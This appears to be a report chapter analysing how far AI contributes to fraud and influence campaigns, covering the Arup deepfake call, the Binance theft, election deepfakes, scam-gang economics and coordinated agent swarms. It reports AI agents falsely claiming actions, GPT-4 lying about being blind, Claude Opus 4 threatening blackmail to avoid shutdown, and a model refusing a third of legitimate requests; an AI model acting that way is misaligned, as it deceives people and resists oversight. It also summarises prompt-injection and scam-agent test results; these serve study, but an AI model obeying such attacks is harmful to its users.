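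A forecast of AI fraud can look accurate even if AI didn't cause the increase in losses. In 2024, the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. People often quote the $40 billion as the future cost of AI fraud, but the starting figure is close to the FBI's total of $12.5 billion for all internet crime in 2023. By 2025 that total had reached about $21 billion. If it grows at the same rate for two more years, it will be about $35 billion in 2027, and the forecast will look nearly right.

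Vendors can also treat one another's warnings as evidence. IT Brief UK collected reactions to the British figures. In one, an industry expert recalled UK Finance's prediction that AI-generated fraud would become the fastest-growing risk and said that this was "now coming true". A rise in all fraud is not enough to confirm the prediction, which would require counts of AI fraud in two different years.

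### Who is making the calls

Call records depend less on victims' guesses. A study of 10,211 scam and spam calls, published in August 2026, found that the callers kept office hours. Software can call at any hour for the same price, so the pattern suggests that people still do much of the work. It also fits insiders' accounts that scam compounds used AI mainly to assist their workers.

Office hours are only indirect evidence, though. A fraudster with fully automated callers would still ring when people are likely to answer. The hours would be more informative if they matched the working day in the caller's own, different time zone, or if the calls stopped for holidays that only the caller's country observes. Spam also includes calls from ordinary sales companies, whose staff work shifts. And a count of calls gives a nuisance call the same weight as a fraud in which somebody loses their house.

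An automated call doesn't necessarily involve AI either, since robocalls, which play a recording to whoever answers, are much older than language models. *Robocalls* (2026) describes a far larger collection, with more than 8.7 million call records from over 100,000 telephone numbers that researchers set up in several countries to attract such calls. The researchers also investigated whether robocallers use speech technology to detect when someone is monitoring them. If the more advanced callers do this and hang up, collections of this kind will make fraud look less advanced than it is.

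### The Arup video call

Individual cases, unlike totals, can show how AI contributed. The best-known case is a fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm, in January 2024. A finance worker in its Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The worker suspected phishing, but was then invited to a video conference and saw fake versions of the finance chief and several other colleagues there.

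The call removed the worker's doubts. The worker made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, to five bank accounts in Hong Kong, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. Hong Kong police made the case public in February without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, said the attackers had not broken into any of its systems.

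The fraudsters may have used simpler technology than a live deepfake. Police believed that they had prepared the footage in advance from public recordings of the executives. The figures on screen asked the worker for an introduction, gave instructions and ended the meeting abruptly, with no real conversation. The fraudsters then continued by message and email. A scripted meeting avoids the hardest part of a deepfake call, which is reacting convincingly to the other person.

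Few cases offer better evidence that AI made a difference, because the worker distrusted the written message but complied after the video call. A skilled impostor on the telephone might also have persuaded the worker, and fraudsters regularly get companies to redirect payments without fake video. However, it is hard to imitate a group of familiar people on video without AI.

The Arup case doesn't show how often the method works. Companies that saw through a fake call had less reason to announce it, and the police didn't publish a list of failed attempts. The failed impersonation of a Ferrari executive did become public, but one success and one failure aren't enough to estimate a success rate.

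### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. Binance published its account of the theft on 3 November, which The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) and Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, both summarise:

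| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloads a tampered tool. Binance notices and replaces the computer, but the attackers have learned who is on the team. |
| September | A second engineer, who is looking for a new job, attends sham interviews and downloads malicious software disguised as a test assignment. |
| 20 October | From the second engineer's computer, the attackers use one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them take over two wallet engineers' computers. |
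| 29 October | The attackers use one wallet engineer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to start moving money. The transfers continue for nearly four hours. |

The interviews were careful social engineering. Someone posing as a project director approached the engineer on a genuine recruitment site. A fake human resources officer then shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to build trust. The engineer also met the supposed chief executive online. The request to download an assignment came near the end of the second interview, when it would have seemed a normal part of applying for a programming job.

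People began linking the theft to AI before anyone had published findings. The day after the theft, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reported a warning that it signalled a wave of AI attacks. Three days later, Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, acknowledged that there was no evidence that AI agents carried out the theft, but thought its speed suggested the attackers had used AI to improve their methods. According to Binance, the attackers ran a malicious script. Ordinary scripts can move money in seconds, so speed is weak evidence of AI.

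Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said AI was "just making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presents this as blaming AI for the breach, although the quotation is about hacking in general. A company that has just lost billions looks less careless if its attackers had a powerful new tool. The article notes that security vendors also stood to benefit.

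Other coverage blamed the victim's own use of AI. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the hack to vibe coding, which means writing software by telling an AI what to build. The more specific account that Muncaster quotes lists "compromised internal AI tooling" as one of several techniques, alongside the sham interviews and malicious downloads.

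In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the clearest assessment of AI's role came from Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore. Segal argued that only the use of Binance's own AI tool was new and none of the other steps "required a model". Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal had a commercial reason to stress deepfake interviewers. Segal instead said there was no reliable way to recognise a fake employer, which makes the assessment more credible.

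The attackers may have used AI in the other steps even though those steps did not require it. They could have used a chatbot to write the recruiter's messages or a face swap to play the chief executive, and the published account would look the same. But North Korean hackers had been running fake job interviews for years before this theft, so it is reasonable to think they could have done so again without AI.

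The internal AI tool's contribution to the loss is harder to judge, because nobody outside the investigation knows what the tool was allowed to do. The attackers reached it from a computer they already controlled, so it played no part in deceiving the engineer. It may have given them access they could not have obtained otherwise, or it may only have helped them get the same access sooner. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that its permissions were part of the problem.

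The economics also suggest that AI was not essential. Binance said it had detected and stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If the theft was the only success in 58 attempts, the attackers took an average of about $60 million per attempt, even after subtracting the roughly $2.85 billion in assets that companies froze. That is easily enough to pay skilled people for months of work. Cheaper messages and calls matter much more to a fraudster who hopes to take $1,000 from each victim.

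### What influence campaigns produce

An influence campaign tries to change opinions, so its harm is harder to measure than stolen money. A report may describe the campaign's output (what it produced), reach (how many people saw it) or effect on what people think and do. Output is the easiest of these to count, but it is the weakest evidence of harm.

AI companies have unusually good evidence about output because they can see what users ask their models to write. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI reported in October 2026. Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. There is little doubt that the operatives used AI, whereas the FBI has to rely on victims to mention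 AI use.

The reports are less useful for estimating how common such operations are. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches on its own service, and operatives can switch to a model on their own computers, where no company sees the prompts. A long list of disrupted operations could mean that abuse is increasing or that detection has improved. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and catching foreign agents is good publicity.

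Anthropic, Google and Meta publish similar reports, but they see different parts of an operation. Anthropic, like OpenAI, sees how operatives use its models. Meta sees what happens on Facebook and Instagram, including the fake accounts and their followers, but may not know which model wrote a post. Google makes a model and also owns YouTube, so it can sometimes see both. A full account of an operation would need both the AI company's logs and the platform's data.

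The best evidence that AI increases output comes from a Russian-linked website that began using AI some time after its launch. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025) compared the site's articles from before and after the change. After adopting AI, the site published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

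In the harm calculation, that means more attempts at roughly the same rate of success per reader. The comparison did not include a similar website that carried on without AI, so new staff, more money or a busy period in the news could have caused part of the increase. The experiment shows that AI did not noticeably weaken the articles, but because the researchers chose what participants read, it does not show how many people would have come across them.

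Experts expected a flood of AI deception in the 2024 American presidential election. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election". Meta later reported that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during that year's major elections. Meta benefits from a low figure, and fact-checkers examine only a small part of what people post and can miss AI content. But they would probably have noticed a flood on the scale that people feared.

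In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. To judge what difference AI made to the deceptive half, they estimated what similar content would have cost to make without it, and concluded that it would usually have been cheap. A campaign can mislead people with an actor, an edited photograph or a real video under a false caption. However, their collection could include only cases that somebody had noticed, and AI video has improved greatly since 2024.

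AI-made material was much more visible in the 2026 midterms, partly because American campaigns used it openly. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes attack ads with scenes such as defaced Bibles and a board game containing a "Death to America" card. Viewers may recognise such scenes as invented and still think worse of the candidate, so the number of deepfakes is a poor measure of how many people were deceived.

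### How many people saw it

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared on X, falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual abuse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that people viewed it more than 850,000 times in the first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The research company Graphika and others linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had made a similar accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

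That is a large audience for a covert operation but a small share of the electorate. Texas has more than 18 million registered voters, so even if every view had come from a different one, fewer than 5% would have seen the video that day. The real share was probably well below that, because people outside Texas also use X and one person can view a video several times. However, the view count leaves out copies on other platforms and news reports about the fake.

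The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did the AI summary at the top of Google's search results, which cited pages that did not mention it. The false story was new, so there was little reliable reporting to contradict it, a gap researchers call a data void.

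This may explain why other tests gave a more reassuring result. Between February and August 2026, Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, asked popular chatbots about common election falsehoods, such as rigged voting machines, and the chatbots consistently rejected them. The chatbots could draw on years of refutations by journalists and officials, but nobody had yet refuted an accusation that was a few hours old. Testing chatbots only on well-known falsehoods will make them look safer than they are during breaking news.

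The evidence doesn't establish Jessica Brandt's claim, in her Council on Foreign Relations article, that chatbots helped the story reach a much broader audience than a social media post ever could. NewsGuard asked the questions itself, so its test shows what the chatbots would have told a voter, but not how many voters asked. Brandt has a stronger argument that a chatbot's answer carries more authority than a post from an unknown account.

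Researchers sometimes grade a campaign's reach with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020. It has six levels, from activity that stays within one community on one platform to an operation that provokes a policy response or a call for violence. OpenAI used it in May 2024 to assess five operations and rated none above level two. The Iranian stories of 2026 got further, because real outlets published some of them. The scale helps identify operations that have spread beyond their own fake accounts, but a high level doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind.

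A campaign can also make many small contacts without any of its posts going viral. In 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts. They interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral, so someone looking only for viral posts would have missed the operation. But an interaction can be as slight as liking a stranger's post, and it would be a mistake to count such contacts as persuasion.

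### Whether it changed anyone's vote

Talarico won the election, so the video didn't lose him the seat. It may still have lost him some votes, but nobody knows how many he would have received without it. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare people who saw the video with similar people who didn't. This is difficult even with the platform's data, because people who see a political video often have different politics from those who don't.

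Assessments published after the vote have not filled this gap. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reports that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements. Their party's heavy losses, like the polling errors in key races, are evidence against a very large effect but can't rule out a small one. AI advertisements could also have been just as effective as the ordinary ones they replaced.

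*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) was published two weeks after the vote, but it summarizes a meeting of researchers held a few days before the vote. It reports that fundamental questions about AI's reliability and effectiveness in elections remain open. One of its main conclusions concerns practical matters, such as election officials' need for more money and better coordination with AI companies.

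Researchers have fairly often measured how much deceptive AI content is produced in real elections, occasionally how many people it reaches, and hardly ever how it affects votes. The closest evidence on votes comes from persuasion experiments, but most of those tested arguments, and a false accusation of a crime could work differently from an argument about basic income. The accusation might change few opinions among people who had already chosen a candidate, or it might keep some of the accused candidate's supporters at home, which a survey about policy would not detect.

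## Estimating what autonomous agents would change

In most of the frauds and influence campaigns that investigators have described, people ran the operation and used AI for some of the work. An AI agent could do more of that work because it doesn't need instructions for each step. How much that would matter depends on which tasks the agent takes over and what would then limit the operation.

### Seven jobs in a deceptive operation

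For each job, the table shows what AI already does and what an agent's memory, persistence and ability to work on its own would add.

| Job | What AI already does | What an agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Finds and profiles people from public information | Can start from a bare email address |
| Keeping up identities | Plays thousands of invented people in real use | Remembers what each one has said |
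| Making contact | Writes and sends first messages | Follows up when nobody answers |
| Conversing | Chats for days or weeks in real use | Handles many people at once and restarts conversations |
| Closing | Obtains donations and small favours in experiments; gangs still use people | Answers objections and operates websites during the same call |
| Moving money | Has made a bank transfer in a test; no documented laundering | Little so far |
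| Learning from failures | Improves against AI targets; small gains with people | Could compare thousands of attempts |

The phishing system tested at Braunschweig could already profile employees from their email addresses. In *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Maroni divided similar work among several agents. Given only an address, they inferred the owner's name and employer, found social media profiles, checked which ones belonged to the right person, picked a topic and wrote an email. When the agents got the name right, recipients clicked on these emails substantially more often than on a generic one. However, the personalised emails went to students on cybersecurity and machine learning courses, while the generic one went to engineering students more broadly, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap.

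Neither system decided who was worth deceiving. Romance-baiting gangs do this during the first few conversations. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to find out a person's job, family background and investment experience, which the gang then used to decide whether to continue. An agent could base the same decision on thousands of earlier conversations, but nobody has tested whether it would choose better than the gangs do.

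A language model on its own makes a poor impostor, because it answers instantly in long, flawless paragraphs and never writes first. Gressel and colleagues' agent had separate parts to make up for such weaknesses during its week of conversations. One summarised each day's chat for the next, another made the messages look like ordinary texting, and a third assessed after a long silence whether the person would welcome a new message. The agent still made mistakes, such as forgetting someone's name, but volunteers readily accepted its apology for being forgetful. The researchers also gave the agent's instructions to models from three companies and asked them 300 times in total whether they were AI, without getting a single admission.

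Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the largest documented case of AI writing most of the messages in conversations with people. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three quarters of the accounts available for matching were AI. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real users, and Anthropic's model Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. Human staff could step in when a user asked for a video call or wanted to move to another platform. The apps made money by selling virtual coins that users needed to keep matching and chatting.

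That is about 169,000 messages a day. If each person wrote one a minute for 12 hours a day, matching that output would take about 234 people, nearly as many as the number who held conversations in the 300-person Myanmar scam division. So AI can already replace that amount of typing. But Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, not typical ones, and the message count doesn't show how many users would have spent less if they had talked to people.

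There is less evidence about whether agents can complete a scam. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) gave GPT-4o a voice and a web browser and had it attempt five telephone scams, five times each. It completed 9 of the 25 attempts, at an average cost of less than $0.75 per success. Its one successful bank transfer took 26 actions and about three minutes, including several retries. However, a researcher played a trusting victim who gave the agent whatever it asked for, so the test shows only that the agent could carry out the steps. Many of the failures came from mishearing details such as a password, and newer voice models should make fewer of these errors.

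AI has also raised more money for charity than professional canvassers, so it can probably handle closing, even though gangs reserve this stage for experienced people because a mistake can waste weeks of work. But laundering requires bank accounts, companies and people willing to move stolen money, and none of the cases or tests here shows an AI agent arranging these for itself.

The clearest signs that agents learn from failure come from tests against other AI systems. In *When LLMs Team Up* (2026), a team of agents tried to extract three secrets from an AI playing an executive. The executive caught the team in each of the first three rounds, but in the fifth the team obtained all three secrets undetected, while an agent working alone obtained one. The gains have been smaller with people. The judge that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on past conversations made AI persuaders only slightly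 more effective. A fraudster could measure success more directly, by whether the victim paid, but a romance-baiting scam takes weeks to produce that result.

No published test follows an agent through all seven jobs, and a test with real victims would be a crime. Researchers often have an AI play the victim instead. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) describes 18,648 simulated conversations between a model playing a fraudster and one playing a victim. Researchers can use simulations like this to compare models and catalogue their tactics, but not to learn how many people would comply, because the simulated victim has no savings to lose and can't get bored and stop replying.

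### Whether agents can work for long enough, and cheaply enough

METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's original results, this length doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that AI capabilities were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The trend may not be enough to conclude that agents will soon handle a whole romance-baiting relationship, which takes about 28 hours if the scammer chats with one victim for half an hour a day over eight weeks.

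That conclusion doesn't follow, because these are largely software tasks with answers a computer can check. Newsroom America notes that models did worse on tasks that required judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In a scam, it is harder for an agent to tell whether a victim is becoming suspicious than to check whether a payment has arrived.

Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, when the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times longer than OpenAI measured in its own work and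 41 times longer than Google measured in its own.

The software results could also underestimate how well agents do in conversation, where an apology is enough to recover from a mistake like forgetting a name, while one wrong line can break a program. A more useful test for fraud would measure how many conversations an agent still has going after 7, 30 and 60 days without human help.

Insiders in the scam compounds said trafficked workers were cheaper than AI, but that may no longer be true. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year on average, slowing to 4.7-fold about two years after a model first reaches that level.

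Suppose, hypothetically, that in mid-2025 an AI conversation cost ten times as much as one with a trafficked worker. AI would become cheaper after about 11 months at the average rate of price decline, or after about 18 months, around the end of 2026, at the slower rate. Roodman and Bye measured prices on mathematics, science and games, not conversation, so these rates may not apply. Still, insiders' descriptions of a cost barrier in 2025 are weak evidence that one will exist in 2027.

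Cheaper AI saves little when most of the money is spent on finding people. In the test that recruited voters through advertisements, cutting the price of AI to one-thirteenth would reduce the cost of a conversation by just over 1%.

### How much one gang could grow

Suppose a scam division has 300 staff. 87% of them converse with victims, as in the Myanmar division, and the other 13% do the closing, management, laundering and technical work. That is 261 people conversing and 39 doing everything else. If AI takes over all the conversations and the 261 move to the other jobs, those jobs have 300 people instead of 39:

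**maximum growth = 1 ÷ share of the work people still do = 1 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 7.7 times**

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up. Here, the calculation assumes that:

- the division keeps its 300 staff and hires nobody else;
- everyone was fully busy before, and each job grows in proportion to the number of victims;
- the people who used to converse do the other jobs as well as the specialists;
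- the AI needs no human help and produces as many victims per conversation as the workers did;
- the division can get all the accounts, targets and laundering it needs.

A gang could grow by more than 7.7 times if it recruited more specialists or if its existing ones had spare time. If they had been busy only half the time, the limit would double to 15.4. The last three assumptions are generous to the gang. The table varies two of them: how many of the 261 can learn the other jobs, and how much of the conversation work still needs a person, for instance to appear on video calls.

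| Share of the 261 who can do the other jobs | No human help with conversations | People still do 10% of the conversation work | People still do 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.7 times | 4.6 times | 3.3 times |
| Half | 4.3 times | 4.3 times | 3.3 times |
| A quarter | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| None | No growth | No growth | No growth |

The lower rows are probably more realistic. Many of these workers follow scripts under threat of violence, while closing requires improvising and reading the victim's emotions. If none of them could close, the gang would earn the same amount with 39 people instead of 300. It might still benefit, because 39 people are much easier to hide from the police.

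Suppose AI takes over closing as well. Gressel and colleagues don't say how the 13% divides between jobs, so assume closing takes up 8 points and the remaining work 5. If all the other staff could do the remaining work, the limit would rise to 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 times. By then, something other than labour would probably be holding the gang back.

### The limits other than labour

How quickly platforms close accounts that look fraudulent can matter more than the price of AI. Gangs need accounts or phone numbers to contact strangers, and insiders said that gangs often paid $70 to $100 for an identity to register a profile. Suppose that each identity costs $85 and reaches 200 people before the platform closes the account, and that one person in 1,000 eventually pays. The gang then needs five identities per victim, which cost $425, a small expense in a fraud that often takes tens of thousands of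 dollars from each victim. If the platform closed each account after it had contacted ten people, the gang would need 100 identities per victim, at a cost of $8,500.

Gangs may run out of people's attention before they run out of accounts. The worker whose records Kinetz described targeted about 50,000 people in a month. If all 261 staff who converse with targets did the same, the division would contact 13 million people a month. If it grew 20-fold, it would contact 261 million, roughly the number of adults in the United States. That worker may have been exceptional, but even at a tenth of the rate, that one enlarged division would contact 26 million people a month. Many of them would also be hearing from other gangs, and would learn to ignore messages from strangers.

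The gang also has to turn the money into something it can spend. Companies froze about 45% of the assets stolen from Binance, even though the attackers were skilled. But Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, so criminals can launder very large sums. Nobody has measured how quickly laundering could expand.

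These limits combine. The next table starts from the 20-fold labour limit and applies one invented assumption at a time:

| Limit | Assumption | Growth still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining staff | People do 5% of the original work | 20 times |
| Accounts and phone numbers | The gang can get 12 times as many | 12 times |
| Message delivery | Half the previous share gets through | 6 times |
| Victims' attention | Recipients respond half as often | 3 times |
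| Money laundering | Launderers can handle 4 times as much | 3 times |

In this example, attention is the final limit. If people kept responding as often as before, six times as many would pay, but takings would only quadruple because of the limit on laundering. If laundering could only double, so would takings, however many people responded. Automating the remaining 5% of the work would make no difference in any of these cases.

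One gang can also grow by taking victims and launderers from its competitors, so a sevenfold increase at that gang could leave total fraud losses almost unchanged.

### When the victim is an agent

Attention is a weaker limit if the target's own AI agent reads the messages. People are beginning to let agents pay bills, shop and answer messages for them, and these agents don't skip messages for lack of time. In the hypothetical phishing campaign from earlier, 100 of the 50,000 readers became victims. If agents had read and answered all 50,000 emails and just 1% had complied, there would have been 500 victims.

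*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents comply with a scammer's requests in a simulated world of more than 30 apps. An AI attacker posed as, for example, a relative or an official and tried to get the agent to send money or reveal sensitive information. The attacker could send messages but could not change the agent's instructions or tamper with its tools. The 320 tasks drew on real fraud cases. In some, the agent could check the story with a truthful contact. In others, it had no way to check, or an accomplice confirmed the lie.

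Attacks succeeded in 16.9% to 84.3% of the Chinese tasks, depending on the model, and in 38.8% to 94.4% of the English ones, which did not include GPT-6. The researchers also tried adding prompt injection, meaning text that orders the agent to ignore its safety rules:

| Agent (Chinese tasks) | Deceptive messages alone | With prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
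| GPT-5.4 with added safety rules | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% |

The added safety rules stopped almost all attacks on GPT-5.4, except when the attacker included injected orders. Opus 4.6 resisted attacks better with the injected orders than without them, perhaps because a blunt order to break the rules revealed the attack. A test of only one kind of attack could therefore rank these agents wrongly.

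None of the models made even a third of the possible checks on the attacker's story. But more checking is not always enough. *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave attackers forged images, documents and websites, and tested seven other models on 608 tasks. In a comparison of attacks with and without this material, agents made 65.1% of checks with it and 54.7% without it, but attacks also succeeded more often with it (29.2% compared with 19.9%). Checking helps only if the agent can reach a source that the attacker doesn't control and recognises what the answer means.

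Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 5, in 7.1% of tasks, but it also refused 27 of 84 legitimate requests, about a third. Users may soon switch from an agent that refuses this often to one that is easier to fool.

These rates don't predict losses in real use. The attackers had a detailed plan for each task and could keep trying for dozens of turns. Outside the test, a bank might stop the payment or ask the user to approve it. But many people may use copies of the same agent, so a fraudster could practise on one until an attack worked, then try it on the others. The developer could then protect every copy with one update, which is impossible with human victims.

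### Deception that nobody asked for

An agent could also deceive people when its user does not intend fraud. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers had given it the task but not told it to lie. In 2025, Anthropic tested several models in a fictional company, and Claude Opus 4 threatened in 96% of runs to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options.

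In a more ordinary example from He and colleagues' first benchmark, agents often claimed to have done things they had not, such as calling the police. Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims in 160 Chinese tasks. The researchers compared the agents' statements with records of their actions, which can show that a claim was false but not why the agent made it. The false claims may have been errors rather than attempts to mislead the attacker, but a user who believed them would be misled either way.

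So far, this evidence shows that agents can deceive or threaten without being told to, but it is of little use for estimating how often this happens to real people. The records of agents that sell products or collect debts would be worth checking, because users reward these agents for getting people to pay.

### Was labour really the main limit?

Gangs are willing to traffic, guard and feed people, so labour must matter a great deal to them. Software would remove the need to do this, and it would leave no compound for the police to raid. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected compound sites in four countries.

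Cheaper conversations could also change who is worth deceiving. At $2 an hour, 28 hours of chatting costs $56. If one person in 50 eventually pays, the gang spends $2,800 on conversation per victim, so it has reason to drop anyone with less than that to lose. If AI cut the cost to $5 per relationship, the gang would spend $250 per victim, and people with modest savings would become worthwhile targets. The one-in-50 rate and the $5 are invented, but any large fall in cost would have this effect.

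Others would argue that reaching people and collecting the money were always the tighter limits. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation that had a fake think tank, copied academic work and an index ranking countries by "sovereignty", but seems to have reached relatively small audiences. Cheap agents would not have solved that problem. The supply of agents is also unlikely to be what limits such campaigns. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

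The dating apps fit the second view at least as well as the first. The studio owned the apps, so no outside platform was closing its fake accounts or blocking their messages. The users had come looking for conversation, and they paid by buying virtual coins, so there was no obviously stolen money to launder. AI labour was enough to expand the business because the studio had already got round the other limits.

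Reach was probably the tighter limit for influence campaigns. For romance-baiting, the calculations above suggest that a gang could grow several times over but not a hundredfold, unless it also found new ways to reach people and move money. Better data from inside these operations could show which view is right:

| What to measure | If labour was the main limit | If reach or cashing out was |
|---|---|---|
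| Victims per 1,000 conversations after a gang automates | Stays about the same | Falls as conversations multiply |
| Closers' and launderers' workload before automation | They wait for new victims | They have a backlog |
| Staff and takings after automation | Takings rise | Staff numbers fall and takings hardly change |
| Losses after an AI company bans the gang | Fall until it finds another model | Hardly change |
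| Losses after police close a laundering service | Hardly change | Fall until it finds another service |

The last two could use events that already happen. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes OpenAI's 2026 ban on accounts in Poipet, Cambodia, that criminals had used for romance, investment and fake police scams. If investigators could link victims' reports to that network, they could compare how much it stole before and after the ban. They would need daily figures, because the gang could switch to another model within days.

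## Testing whether groups of coordinated agents can fake public agreement

AI agents can agree with one another in public, which is useful to an influence campaign but of little use to a romance scammer. Most readers of a local forum will ignore one stranger who calls a new clinic unsafe, but if ten strangers with different jobs and writing styles say so over a month, it looks like public opinion, even if one operator runs all ten accounts.

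Schroeder and colleagues described this danger in *Science* on 22 January 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep their identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Such agents could join a community, pick up its slang and earn trust before promoting anything. The Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* calls the result "synthetic consensus", an illusion of widespread agreement that can shift opinions even when people dispute the individual claims.

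The *Science* article is a policy paper that presents the harms as conditional on how platforms and governments behave. It reports no new experiment, so the evidence for each step towards those harms has to come from other studies. The agents must keep their identities consistent, pass unnoticed and coordinate. People must then change their minds because several voices agree, and the change must spread to others.

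### Why independence matters

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and then five people who looked into it separately all say it is true. If each opinion multiplies the odds by 1.5, together they multiply them by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises the probability to 88%. If one operator wrote all five opinions, the reader should multiply the odds by 1.5 only once, which gives 60%. Even 60% is too high if the operator would have promoted the claim whether or not it was true, because the opinions are then no evidence and the probability should stay at 50%.

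Readers usually don't know which situation they are in. Suppose an independent person would endorse a true claim 60% of the time and a false one 40% of the time, while a single operator would decide once, with the same accuracy, and repeat the answer through all five accounts. If *s* is the chance that one operator runs them all, then five endorsements should multiply the odds by:

**[0.6*s* + 0.6⁵(1 − *s*)] ÷ [0.4*s* + 0.4⁵(1 − *s*)]**

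| Chance that one operator runs all five accounts | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.6 | 88% |
| 1% | 5.9 | 85% |
| 10% | 2.6 | 73% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 62% |
| 100% | 1.5 | 60% |

If readers think there is a 10% chance that one operator runs all five accounts, the accounts' agreement loses most of its value as evidence. This is because five independent people would often disagree, while one operator's accounts never would, so agreement makes a single operator more likely. Once readers suspect that coordinated fake accounts are common, five neighbours who honestly agree will also be much less convincing.

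The calculation applies only to the number of speakers. Five good arguments deserve attention even if one operator wrote them all, so a fair experiment has to keep the arguments the same and change only how many speakers present them.

### Keeping up identities and passing unnoticed

AI can already run thousands of personas in private chats, as the dating apps showed. Public accounts are harder to sustain because anyone can compare their old posts. In *SimSpark* (2025), participants spotted simulated users by their inconsistencies. One simulated user posted a heartfelt prayer after a shooting, then wrote "Happy coding everyone!" An agent with a good memory should avoid such mistakes, but staying consistent for months in the same community is much harder than doing so over a handful of posts.

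People are poor at noticing bots even when looking for them. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a social media platform built for research. Of its 305 accounts, 80 were bots that had learned by trial and error to gain influence without triggering a detector. The other 225 belonged to people who had agreed to take part, though only 86 were active. Each day, participants reported the accounts they suspected, with a bonus for accuracy.

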